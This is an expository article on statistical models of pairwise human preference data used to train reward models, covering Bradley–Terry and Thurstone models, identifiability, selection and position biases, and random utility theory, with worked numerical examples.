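# Probabilistic models of pairwise human preference data and their identifiability

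## Pairwise preference data and what it means to identify a preference

A pairwise preference dataset is a collection of choices between two things. For language models, a person reads two responses to a prompt, the text that a user types, and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train chatbots toward answers that people like. Statisticians treat each choice as partly random, with a probability that depends on unobserved numbers measuring how good people think each response is. The problem of identifiability is to work out what we could learn about these numbers from an unlimited supply of choices.

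### What a record contains and where it comes from

In a pairwise comparison, a person, called the annotator, chooses between two responses to a prompt. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write each comparison as a triplet (x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is the prompt, y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected.

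Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many chatbots. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred GPT-4's response. The record contains the choice but not the reason for it. The annotator may have cared about the name, the fuller sentence or the advice to check, and a single comparison isn't enough to tell which.

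The responses usually come from the developer's own models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The researchers hired 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test. The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the training set for this step covered about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons, so rankings are an efficient way to get many pairs from one reading.

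What a model can learn from preference data depends heavily on which responses are paired. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several sources for the losing response, including the same model, an earlier version of it, a generator built to produce bad answers, and human writers. If every losing response is obviously bad, the data may help a model learn about format and crude refusals but contain almost no information about subtle truthfulness.

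Paid contractors are only one source of preference data, and Lambert describes some others in *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback. OpenAI has shown ordinary ChatGPT users two responses side by side, and Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by votes, let visitors declare a tie. Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better, with no middle option. Whatever the original format, almost everyone reduces the answers to a chosen response and a rejected one before training.

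Developers usually use the data to train a reward model, a function (nearly always a neural network) that takes any prompt and response and outputs a score. They fit it so that chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The reward model then takes the place of the annotators while developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model mostly reflects the preferences of their own contractors and researchers.

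### Why people compare and do not rate

A developer could instead ask for a mark out of ten. Marks seem to provide more information, since two marks also show which item is higher, while a comparison gives only one bit. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this argument with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task went to 100 workers, who were randomly assigned a version that asked for numbers or one that asked which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numerical answers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted the errors in both sets.

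Direct comparison was faster and had a lower error rate than giving numbers in all seven tasks. Error rates differed most for distances between cities, at 17% for comparisons and 46% for numbers. Times differed most for counting spelling mistakes, where the median worker took 144 seconds to compare and 525 to give numbers. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two items by mentally scoring each and checking which score is higher. The advantage in error rate was much smaller for rating advertising taglines, the task closest to judging a chatbot, at 29% against 31%. Because a tagline has no correct rating, "error" in that task meant disagreement among the workers.

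*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) also suggests that seeing two responses together changes the judgment. The researchers collected ratings from 1 to 7 for responses shown one at a time, and then for responses shown in pairs. The two sets of ratings were inconsistent on 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to annotators attending to different qualities in the two settings. If so, the two methods measure somewhat different things, and the paired judgment isn't necessarily more accurate.

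Ratings are also hard to calibrate. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people, whereas judging one item better than another needs no shared scale. Ratings tend to bunch at the top too, and once many items have full marks, their ratings no longer distinguish the best from the good. According to Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) in *The Benefits of Diversity*, most published findings favour comparisons, and they know of only one paper that argues the opposite.

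However, Fageot and colleagues and Goldberger and Rudi both regard ratings as easier to collect, which seems to contradict the Mechanical Turk timings. This is probably because the tasks differ. Typing a number for the distance between two cities is slow, but giving one long text a thumbs up or down is quicker than reading two texts to compare them. The two 2026 papers recommend collecting both ratings and comparisons.

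Ratings also carry information about the general level of quality, which comparisons lack. Two terrible responses can produce the same pattern of choices as two excellent ones.

### Three responses and their scores

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. Response A explains it correctly and briefly, response B correctly but with digressions, and response C gets the physics wrong. Let their scores be 2, 1 and 0, where a score is the hidden number that a model assigns to a response for a given prompt. Economists tend to call this number utility, and machine-learning researchers call it reward.

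To get from scores to choices, one needs a rule that turns a difference between two scores into a probability. The most common rule uses the logistic function,

σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

where e is about 2.718. The function equals 0.5 at t = 0, climbs toward 1 as t grows and falls toward 0 as t becomes very negative. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that one response beats another is σ of the first score minus the second:

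- A beats B with probability σ(2 − 1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731.
- A beats C with probability σ(2 − 0) = 1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.881.

B also beats C with probability 0.731, because the gap is again one point. Annotators comparing A and B therefore choose the weaker response, B, about 27% of the time, and they choose C, whose physics is wrong, over A about 12% of the time.

Taking log-odds reverses this calculation. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For A against B, the odds are 0.731 / 0.269, or about 2.72, and the log-odds are 1. For A against C, the odds are about 7.39 and the log-odds are 2. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two scores, so each additional point of difference multiplies the odds by e. The model's logistic curve follows from a particular assumption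 about the noise in people's judgments.

The model dates from the 1920s. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone described a comparison as a contest between two impressions with bell-curve noise. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, working on chess tournaments, proposed that players win in proportion to their *Spielstärken*, or "playing strengths". Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's formula in 1952, and it was named after them. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice from sets of any size, so some writers call it the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes its later use in work on wine tasting, journal citations and animal behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning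 from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) fitted it to people's choices between one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and later researchers applied the method to language models.

### What identifiability means

The symbol θ stands for everything unknown in a model, which in the example is the list of three scores. Each possible θ assigns a probability to every possible observation, and P_θ denotes all of these probabilities together. Two values θ and θ′ are observationally equivalent when P_θ = P_θ′. Every observation is then equally likely under both, so no amount of data can favour either. A parameter is identifiable when it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent versions of the model. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) state this definition for any function of the parameters, so one feature of a model can be identifiable while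 another is not.

In the example, scores of 7, 6 and 5 have the same differences as 2, 1 and 0, so each comparison has the same probability under both sets. The score of A is therefore not identifiable, since it is 2 in one set and 7 in the other. The gap between A and B is identifiable, provided that annotators compare the two, because it is 1 in every equivalent set. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 are not equivalent, because under them A would beat B 88.1% of the time.

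Identifiability is a property of a model together with a way of collecting data. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data collected that way would determine it. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of more than two dozen uses of the term in economics, Lewbel (2018) asks whether someone who knew the whole population behind the data would then know the parameter. The collection method limits what even unlimited data can reveal. Lewbel gives the example of an experimenter who chooses a temperature for each trial but learns nothing about temperatures the apparatus cannot reach. Similarly, a developer who only shows annotators A and B learns nothing about C, however many people take part.

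Estimation error is a separate problem, which arises after the question of identifiability. Suppose 100 annotators independently compare A with B once each. Chance will typically move the share choosing A by four or five percentage points, and the estimated gap will typically miss the true value of 1 by a little over 0.2. With 10,000 comparisons, the typical error in the gap falls to about 0.02. The additional comparisons still don't help us choose between 2, 1, 0 and 7, 6, 5, because both sets of values have the same gaps.

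Prediction accuracy does not show whether scores are identifiable either. Those two sets of scores make identical predictions, so testing them on new comparisons cannot distinguish them. Someone who knew the true scores and always picked the higher one would still be wrong about A against B 27% of the time, because the annotators' choices are random. Accuracy can also miss differences that the data can identify. Scores of 20, 10 and 0 lead to the same picks as 2, 1 and 0, and so to the same accuracy, but they imply that A would beat B more than 9,999 times in 10,000.

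A parameter can also be identifiable in a model that is false. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 60 to 40, no three Bradley–Terry scores can produce that pattern. The model's score gaps are still identifiable, because identifiability depends on the model's formula and on which pairs annotators see, not on whether their behaviour fits the formula. Poor fit is a practical concern, however. Lambert argues that real preferences drift during labelling, shift with the framing of the question and are sometimes cyclic.

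Identification also comes in degrees. A parameter is point identified when only one value is compatible with unlimited data. For example, if annotators choose A over B 73.1% of the time, then A's score in the Bradley–Terry model must be 1 higher than B's. A parameter is partially identified when the data exclude some values but leave more than one. If we drop the logistic curve and assume only that the response with the higher score wins more than half of the comparisons, we can still infer from the same 73.1% that A's score is higher than B's, but not by how much.

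A parameter is generically identified when identification fails only on a set of parameter values of measure zero, meaning that a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of landing in that set. Lewbel works through the textbook example of supply and demand. An economist can recover the slope of the supply curve from how price and quantity respond to buyers' incomes, unless income has exactly zero effect on demand. If the effect is close to zero but not exactly zero, the slope is still identifiable but very hard to estimate.

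## Joint and conditional choice probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that annotators choose response A when shown A and B. Before they see the pair, someone writes a prompt, a developer picks two responses to it, and a computer puts one of them first. Each of these steps affects how often a given record appears in the data, so to learn about preferences, we have to separate the annotators' choices from the earlier steps.

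### The steps behind one record

Let x stand for the prompt, {y, y′} for the pair of responses regardless of order, and o for the display order, meaning which response is on the left or at the top. The joint distribution gives the probability of the whole record, and it is a product of four factors:

P(x, {y, y′}, o, choice) = P(x) · P({y, y′} | x) · P(o | x, {y, y′}) · P(choice | x, {y, y′}, o)

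Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 asks why the sky is blue, that half of the comparisons for this prompt are between responses A and B, and that A appears first in half of those. Suppose also that annotators choose A over B with probability 0.731 in either order, so P(A wins | prompt, pair, order) = 0.731, where the vertical bar means "given". The joint probability that a random record has this prompt, this pair, A first and A as the winner is then 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.731, or about 0.00018. This number is small because the prompt is rare, even though annotators usually choose A over B.

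This factorisation holds for any data, since it follows from the definition of conditional probability. A modeller makes assumptions only when giving a factor a particular form, such as the Bradley–Terry formula for the last one.

Pukdee and colleagues call the first two factors together the comparison distribution. It describes how often each prompt and pair appears in the data, whichever response wins. Developers control much of this distribution, and may do so for reasons unrelated to preferences. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two suggested code completions, each from a different model. Programmers have to wait for the slower model, so the researchers showed fast pairs more often, while keeping enough randomness to cover the others. This reduced the median wait from 1.61 seconds, when all pairs were equally likely, to 1.07 seconds.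 How often a pair appears in their data therefore depends partly on the models' speed.

### From triples to choice probabilities

In a dataset of triples, let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a random record has prompt x, with y chosen and y′ rejected. Then P(x, y′, y) is the probability that a random record has the same prompt, with y′ chosen and y rejected.

Apart from display order, which the triples omit, these probabilities contain the same information as the factors above. Multiplying the frequency of a prompt and pair by the probability of each choice gives the triples. To go the other way, note that whenever annotators compare y with y′, exactly one of them wins. The frequency of the comparison is therefore the sum of two triple probabilities:

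P(x, {y, y′}) = P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)

By Bayes' rule, the probability that y wins, given that annotators are comparing these two responses, is the probability of both events divided by the probability of the comparison. Writing y ≻ y′ for "y beats y′", this gives the conditional choice probability:

P(y ≻ y′ | x, {y, y′}) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

In this example, the only prompt is the one about the blue sky, and its three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Half of the comparisons are between A and B, 30% are between B and C, and 20% are between A and C. The table gives the probability of each possible triple and the conditional probability calculated from it.

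| Chosen | Rejected | Joint probability | Recovered conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.5 × 0.731 = 0.366 | 0.366 / 0.5 = 0.731 |
| B | A | 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.134 | 0.134 / 0.5 = 0.269 |
| B | C | 0.3 × 0.731 = 0.219 | 0.219 / 0.3 = 0.731 |
| C | B | 0.3 × 0.269 = 0.081 | 0.081 / 0.3 = 0.269 |
| A | C | 0.2 × 0.881 = 0.176 | 0.176 / 0.2 = 0.881 |
| C | A | 0.2 × 0.119 = 0.024 | 0.024 / 0.2 = 0.119 |

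The joint probabilities alone are a poor guide to preference. A beats B in 37% of all records and beats C in only 18%, although A is more likely to win against C than against B. Win counts have the same problem. A wins 54% of records and B wins 35%, but if the developer devoted 80% of comparisons to B against C and 10% to each of the other pairs, B would win 61% and A only 16%, even though people's preferences were the same.

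The formula is also undefined for a pair that never appears, since it becomes zero divided by zero. Predicting the preference for such a pair requires a model that links it to other comparisons.

A conditional choice probability exists even if nobody compared the responses. Some developers build triples by taking the chosen response from a good generator and the rejected one from a bad generator. If the good one writes A 50% of the time and B 30% of the time, while the bad one writes A 10% of the time and B 30%, then triples with A chosen over B have probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the reverse have probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The conditional probability that A is chosen over B is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.03) ≈ 83%, which depends only on how often each generator writes each response.

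### Fitting the joint or the conditional distribution

There are two ways to fit a model to triples. Joint fitting, which Pukdee and colleagues call generative, looks for parameters that make the whole triple probable. It minimises the average of

−log P_φ(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where φ stands for the parameters of a model of entire records. The fitted probabilities then go through the same division as in the table. Conditional fitting, or discriminative fitting, takes the prompt and the pair as given and minimises the average of

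−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where r is the function that assigns scores. This is the usual way to train a reward model. Liu and colleagues compare the prompt to a covariate in statistics. A patient's age is a covariate in a medical trial, for example, and the analyst uses it to predict the outcome without having to explain how old the patients are.

In the sky example, the two approaches give the same answer. The six joint probabilities sum to 1, so five are free, and these correspond to two free pair frequencies and three choice probabilities. The log of a joint probability is the log of the pair's frequency plus the log of the choice probability. If no parameter appears in both terms, we can fit each term separately, and the pair frequencies have no effect on the estimated preferences. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 records compare A with B, and each pair's choice probability is a separate parameter.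 Both approaches then estimate the probability that A beats B as the fraction of those 5,000 comparisons that A won.

Joint and conditional fitting can give different answers when a parameter appears in both terms. Suppose a developer pairs responses of similar quality. How often responses A and B are paired then contains information about the gap between their scores, and a joint model can use it to estimate the scores more precisely. But if the developer specifies the pairing rule wrongly, the mistake will distort the estimates. Conditional fitting avoids this risk because the developer's reason for pairing A and B doesn't affect which one an annotator chooses once shown both.

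Joint fitting also requires modeling the text of the prompts and responses, a far larger task than predicting a choice between two responses. Pukdee and colleagues show that with unlimited data, joint and conditional fitting both recover the true conditional probabilities for the pairs that appear in the data, if the model family includes those probabilities. Someone interested only in preferences therefore has little reason to model the text as well.

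In conditional fitting, the comparison distribution still determines how much weight each pair gets. These weights affect only the precision of the estimates if the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right, but otherwise they also affect which scores the estimates converge to.

Some developers choose new pairs based on earlier answers to reduce the amount of labelling. The sampling terms still drop out if the model accounts for all the answers that guided the selection, because the pairing rule then depends on choices already in the data and contains no further information about the scores.

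### When tastes affect the prompts and pairs

So far, the annotators have been interchangeable. Now let c stand for the kind of annotator, for example a doctor or a layperson. The conditional choice probability in the data is a weighted average over kinds:

P(y ≻ y′ | x, {y, y′}) = Σ_c P(c | x, {y, y′}) · P(y ≻ y′ | x, {y, y′}, c)

The weights are the shares of each kind among the people who saw this prompt and this pair, which may differ from the shares in the population. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the target as the probability that an annotator drawn at random from the whole target population prefers y. The two definitions agree if the developer assigns prompts and pairs at random, but they can differ when people write their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do.

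*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more questions about niche topics than other people do and also have a stronger preference for technical answers. Suppose that experts make up 20% of the population and choose a technical response over a plain one 90% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. A random member of the population prefers the technical response with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. But if experts are eight times as likely to ask the question, they make up two-thirds of the people who see the pair, and the technical response will win about 70% of the comparisons in the data. Conditional fitting will recover this 70% accurately, and more data will not move the estimate toward 42%.

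The developer can use the 70% figure if the same mix of people will keep asking the question, because it describes the people who will read the answer. It is wrong as an estimate of what the general public prefers, or of what experts and laypeople would each prefer on questions they rarely ask.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a problem of causal inference. They regard the prompt and the pair as a treatment, like a drug in a trial, and the choice as its outcome. Each person has a potential answer to every possible comparison, and we observe only the answers to the comparisons that the person received. They prove that the choice rates in the data equal the average potential answers in the population under three conditions:

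- The recorded choice is the person's potential answer to the comparison they saw.
- People's potential answers are independent of which comparisons they receive.
- Every prompt and pair has some chance of appearing.

Given these conditions and the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of the choice rates identify the differences in score.

Users who write their own prompts can violate the second condition. If the data show who is an expert, the developer can correct for this in the example by estimating the 90% and the 30% separately and weighting them by 20% and 80%. This only works if some laypeople have also seen the pair. Often the data do not show what kind of person is answering, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for their reasons or collecting background information about them. They regard random assignment of prompts and responses across a representative population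 as the gold standard. However, random assignment means that many people will judge answers to questions they would never have asked.

The third condition can't be met in practice for whole texts, because almost every possible response is missing from any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace texts with their relevant features, such as truthfulness, and require every combination of features to have some chance of appearing. They tested how much near-violations matter by simulating annotators who gave a weight of one quarter to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in the training data, the reward model was right on 64.5% of new pairs in which they were negatively correlated. With a training correlation of 0.9, this fell to 57.8%. Accuracy on pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so testing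 on such pairs would have missed most of the loss. All combinations do occur in this experiment, although some are rare, so the scores would still be identifiable with unlimited data.

Their second experiment removes the overlap. The public dataset HH-RLHF has one set of prompts judged for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The researchers used a version with synthetic labels that score every pair by both criteria, and varied how often the annotator's criterion matched the type of prompt. When they always matched in training, all three reward models tested scored just below 55% on mismatched cases, where chance is 50%. Although the models had the annotator's criterion as an input, the training data contained no helpfulness judgments on prompts from the harmlessness set, or the reverse. Accuracy improved as the researchers added more mismatched cases, and a network designed to ignore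 the type of prompt gained most when mismatches were rare.

Random assignment does not help if people misperceive what they see. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) studies a user who repeatedly picks one of several options and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Suppose an option succeeds 80% of the time but the user notices only half of all successes. This user's choices follow the same distribution as those of a user who notices every success but for whom the option succeeds 40% of the time, so an observer who sees only choices cannot tell the two users apart.

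Intervening can help identify a different bias, confirmation bias. If the observer forces a long run of failures on an option, an unbiased user abandons it, while a user with strong confirmation bias discounts the failures and keeps picking it. This test does not help identify the user who overlooks half of the successes, because that user sees failures correctly. These results concern repeated choices with feedback and do not carry over directly to single comparisons of two texts.

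### Display order

People may also favour whichever response they see first. A simple model adds a bonus b to the log-odds of the first response. Suppose the better response scores 0.5 higher than the other, and b is 0.3. When the better response comes first, its log-odds of winning are 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and it wins 69% of the time. When it comes second, they are 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and it wins 55% of the time. The average of the two log-odds is the score gap of 0.5, and half the difference between them is b.

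If the better response always comes first, we observe only the 69%. A gap of 0.5 with a bonus of 0.3 fits this, but so does a gap of 0.8 with no bonus, or no gap with a bonus of 0.8. *PerSo* (2026) has a real example, from a test in which people and language models chose between two persuaders. Most of the items the human annotators saw had the correct answer second, so a tendency to pick the second option could reflect good judgment or position bias.

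A second round of data collection with random order can sometimes correct for position effects in data collected in a fixed order. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) collected ratings of AI responses in two waves and randomised the order only in the second. It used a regression on both waves to estimate how position affected ratings, then adjusted the ratings from the first wave.

Showing every pair in both orders is sufficient but not always necessary. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact condition for a model with one score per response and one constant bonus. Comparisons must link all the responses, directly or through others, and the bonuses must not cancel around at least one closed loop of comparisons.

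To see how such a loop works in the sky example, suppose A always comes before B, B before C, and A before C, with a bonus of 0.3 for the first response. The log-odds in favour of the first response are then 1.3, 1.3 and 2.3. The score gap between A and C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, so adding the first two log-odds and subtracting the third leaves one bonus, 0.3. This works only if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, because a real inconsistency in people's preferences would also look like a bonus.

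The loop method fails in a common design, where a developer compares only new-model responses with old-model responses and always puts the new model's response first. The bonuses then cancel around every loop, so giving each of the new model's responses 0.3 extra points would fit the data just as well as a bonus of 0.3 for first position.

Randomising the order without recording it solves only part of the problem. The choice probability in such data is the average of the probabilities for the two orders, and the log-odds of that average generally differ from the average of the two log-odds. For a true gap of 0.5, the difference is negligible with a bonus of 0.3, because the two probabilities are 69% and 55% and their average corresponds to a gap of 0.49. With a bonus of 1.8, the apparent gap shrinks to 0.25. The distortion also depends on the size of the gap, so, as Cai and colleagues point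 out, there is generally no set of Bradley–Terry scores that fits the averaged probabilities exactly. For example, if A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the bonus is 1.8, the apparent gaps are 0.52 from A to B, 0.52 from B to C and 1.17 from A to C. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the gap from A to C would equal the sum of the other two.

A bonus of 1.8 is plausible. Chi and colleagues collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users on pairs of code completions shown in random order. Users chose the top completion 86% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1.8. The interface may explain part of the effect, because users pressed Tab to accept the top completion but Shift and Tab to accept the bottom one. The researchers doubt that people pressed Tab by reflex, since the median time before choosing the top completion was six seconds. However, six seconds is enough to read one completion,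 find it acceptable and ignore the other.

The regression behind their leaderboard has no term for position, even though they recorded it. Its scores range only from −0.15 to 0.07. If the position bonus were 1.8 for every user and every pair, the true gaps between scores would be about twice as large.

Other studies of people have found smaller order effects or none. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, listed equally rated answers from oldest to newest until August 2009, when it switched to random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used the change as a natural experiment and found that older answers were up to 30% more likely to win a user's vote when they came first than when the order was random. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), people chose between two answers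 to problems about analogies between stories. Across 720 judgments, they were right 78% of the time whether the correct answer came first or second.

None of these studies looked at paid annotators comparing two chatbot responses, and the range of results suggests that a developer should not use a bonus estimated from someone else's data. The range also makes it risky to assume that people have no bonus. Cai and colleagues estimate a separate bonus for each AI judge but leave it out of their formula for human judgments.

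The bonus may not be constant within a dataset either. In an earlier count from the same coding tool, its host, Arena, reported that programmers accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completions 86.7% of the time when they were on top and 23.4% when they were at the bottom. For Gemini Flash, the rates were 85% and 12.8%. These rates imply a log-odds bonus of about 1.5 in Sonnet's comparisons and 1.8 in Flash's, although the calculation is rough because it pools many opponents.

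If the bonus can differ freely from pair to pair, loops no longer help. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that any set of scores can then fit the choice probabilities if each pair's bonus makes up the difference. Showing each pair in both orders and recording the order solves this for a position bonus, because averaging a pair's two log-odds cancels its bonus. It does not help with a bonus for eye-catching formatting, which stays with the response when the order changes.

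## Random utility models of a choice between two responses

In the sky example, annotators choose B over A about 27% of the time, although A has the higher score. The Bradley–Terry formula gives this figure but doesn't explain why anyone would choose B. A random utility model explains it by adding random noise to each response's score and assuming that the annotator chooses the response with the higher total. Different kinds of noise lead to different formulas for the choice probabilities, including the Bradley–Terry formula.

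### From noise to a choice probability

Let u_A be the score of response A and ε_A the noise added to it. The annotator chooses A over B when u_A + ε_A is greater than u_B + ε_B. Rearranging this gives

P(A beats B) = P(ε_B − ε_A < u_A − u_B) = F(u_A − u_B),

where F(t) is the probability that the difference between the two noise terms is less than t. F is the link function, which turns a gap between scores into a probability. With scores of 2 and 1, suppose the noise on one occasion adds 0.3 to A and 1.6 to B. The totals are then 2.3 and 2.6, and the annotator chooses B.

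Modellers usually assume that the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The difference between two such terms is then symmetric about zero, so F(0) = 0.5 and F(t) + F(−t) = 1.

### Gumbel noise gives the Bradley–Terry model

The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Statisticians use it to model the largest of many random values, such as a river's highest level in a year. A standard Gumbel variable is at most x with probability exp(−e^(−x)), and its standard deviation is about 1.28.

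Let a = e^(u_A) and b = e^(u_B). Adding the score u_A to the noise shifts the curve to the right, so the total for A is at most x with probability

exp(−e^(−(x − u_A))) = exp(−a·e^(−x)).

Differentiating this gives the density of A's total, a·e^(−x)·exp(−a·e^(−x)). A wins when its total is some value x and B's total is below x. Because the noise terms are independent, we can multiply the density for A by the probability for B and add up over all x:

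P(A beats B) = ∫ a·e^(−x) · exp(−a·e^(−x)) · exp(−b·e^(−x)) dx.

Substituting s = e^(−x) turns this into an easy integral from 0 to infinity:

P(A beats B) = ∫ a·e^(−(a + b)s) ds = a / (a + b).

Dividing the top and bottom by a gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))), which is σ(u_A − u_B), the Bradley–Terry formula. For scores of 2 and 1, a is 7.39 and b is 2.72, so A wins with probability 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.731, as before.

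### Normal noise gives Thurstone's model

Now suppose each noise term is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs, s² + s² = 2s². Its standard deviation is therefore s√2, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / (s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If s is 1, a gap of 1 gives Φ(0.707), or 76%.

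This is the simplest of five cases in Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which differ in how much they assume about the noise. Thurstone's version, Case V, also lets the noise terms have a common correlation r, which changes the variance of the difference to 2s²(1 − r). Yellott's *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) proves that neither s nor r can be identified from choices in this model, because rescaling the scores makes up for any change in either.

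Hamilton and colleagues describe a rationale for both normal and Gumbel noise that Thompson and Singh published in 1967. Suppose an impression is built from many small stimuli. Its noise is approximately normal if the impression is the average of the stimuli, and approximately Gumbel, for many common types of stimulus, if it is the strongest of them. It isn't obvious which case is closer to what happens when someone reads two paragraphs about the sky, so this rationale is a weak reason for preferring either model for text.

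### Choosing from three or more responses

With Gumbel noise, the same integral gives the choice probabilities for any number of responses. If C has score u_C and c = e^(u_C), annotators choose A from all three with probability a / (a + b + c). In the sky example, they choose A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%.

These probabilities satisfy Luce's choice axiom. Let P_T(i) be the probability of choosing option i from a set T, and let S be a smaller set within T that contains i. The axiom states that

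P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σ_k P_T(k), summing over the options k in S.

The odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Removing C raises A's share to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245) = 0.731, which is also its probability of beating B in a direct comparison.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known counterexample to Luce's axiom, which it credits to Debreu (1960). Suppose commuters are evenly divided between a red bus and a blue bus. A second company then adds another red bus, and commuters are indifferent between the two red ones. People who prefer blue have no reason to change, so the blue bus should keep half the passengers. Under Luce's axiom, however, the odds between any two of the buses must be even, so each bus gets a third of the passengers and the share travelling by red bus rises from a half to two-thirds.

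This problem comes from assuming that the noise is independent, so replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise doesn't solve it. When three options have equal scores and independent noise from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest total. The assumption is wrong here because someone who likes one red bus today will also like the other. Models with correlated utilities drop the assumption, and they are also useful for studying differences between people.

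Language models often produce the equivalent of a second red bus. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, with many paraphrases of each. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal the problem, because all three pairs of buses split commuters 50 to 50, as three unrelated options with equal scores would.

The Plackett–Luce model extends Luce's formula to rankings. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. The probability of a ranking is the product of the probabilities of these picks:

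P(A, then B, then C) = a / (a + b + c) × b / (b + c) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

Fang and colleagues note that adding one Gumbel draw to each score and sorting the totals gives the same distribution of rankings. Each pair within a ranking therefore obeys the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, the probabilities of the three rankings that place A above B sum to 0.731.

The pairs within a ranking are not independent, because they share the same draws. Three separate comparisons of A, B and C, each with fresh noise, would form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse) about 13% of the time, but a single ranking can never contain one. A developer who splits a ranking of four responses into six pairs and treats them as independent will therefore be too confident in the estimated scores.

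### Whether pairwise choices single out Gumbel noise

Gumbel noise leads to the Bradley–Terry formula, but Yellott shows that other kinds of noise do too. The formula only requires the difference between the two noise terms to follow a logistic distribution.

The simplest alternative is Gumbel noise with its sign reversed, so that the long tail is on the left. Reversing both terms reverses their difference, and the distribution of that difference is symmetric, so every pairwise probability stays the same. Choices among three responses do change:

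| Noise | A beats B | A beats C | A best of three | B best of three | C best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Reversed Gumbel | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.702 | 0.245 | 0.053 |

Even unlimited pairwise comparisons could not distinguish the two rows. Yellott also cites a distribution, constructed by Laha in 1964, that is neither Gumbel nor reversed Gumbel but gives the same logistic distribution of differences. Its formula fills a page, and Yellott doubts that anyone would want to base a theory of choice on it.

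Normal noise is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent variables is normal, both variables must be normal. So if the link function is exactly Φ, independent noise terms with a common distribution must be normal.

Yellott proves that if choices from pairs and triples all satisfy Luce's axiom, then independent noise with a common distribution must be Gumbel, though its location and scale are not determined. Triples contain more information than pairs because choosing A from three options depends jointly on two noise differences, B's minus A's and C's minus A's, which both include A's noise.

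*On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (Yellott, 1978) disproves Yellott's conjecture that choices among three options identify every other noise distribution as well as Gumbel noise. It gives pairs of wavy distributions that produce the same probabilities for every choice among three options. The result for Gumbel noise still holds, and choices from sets of all sizes together do distinguish any two distributions that differ by more than location and scale.

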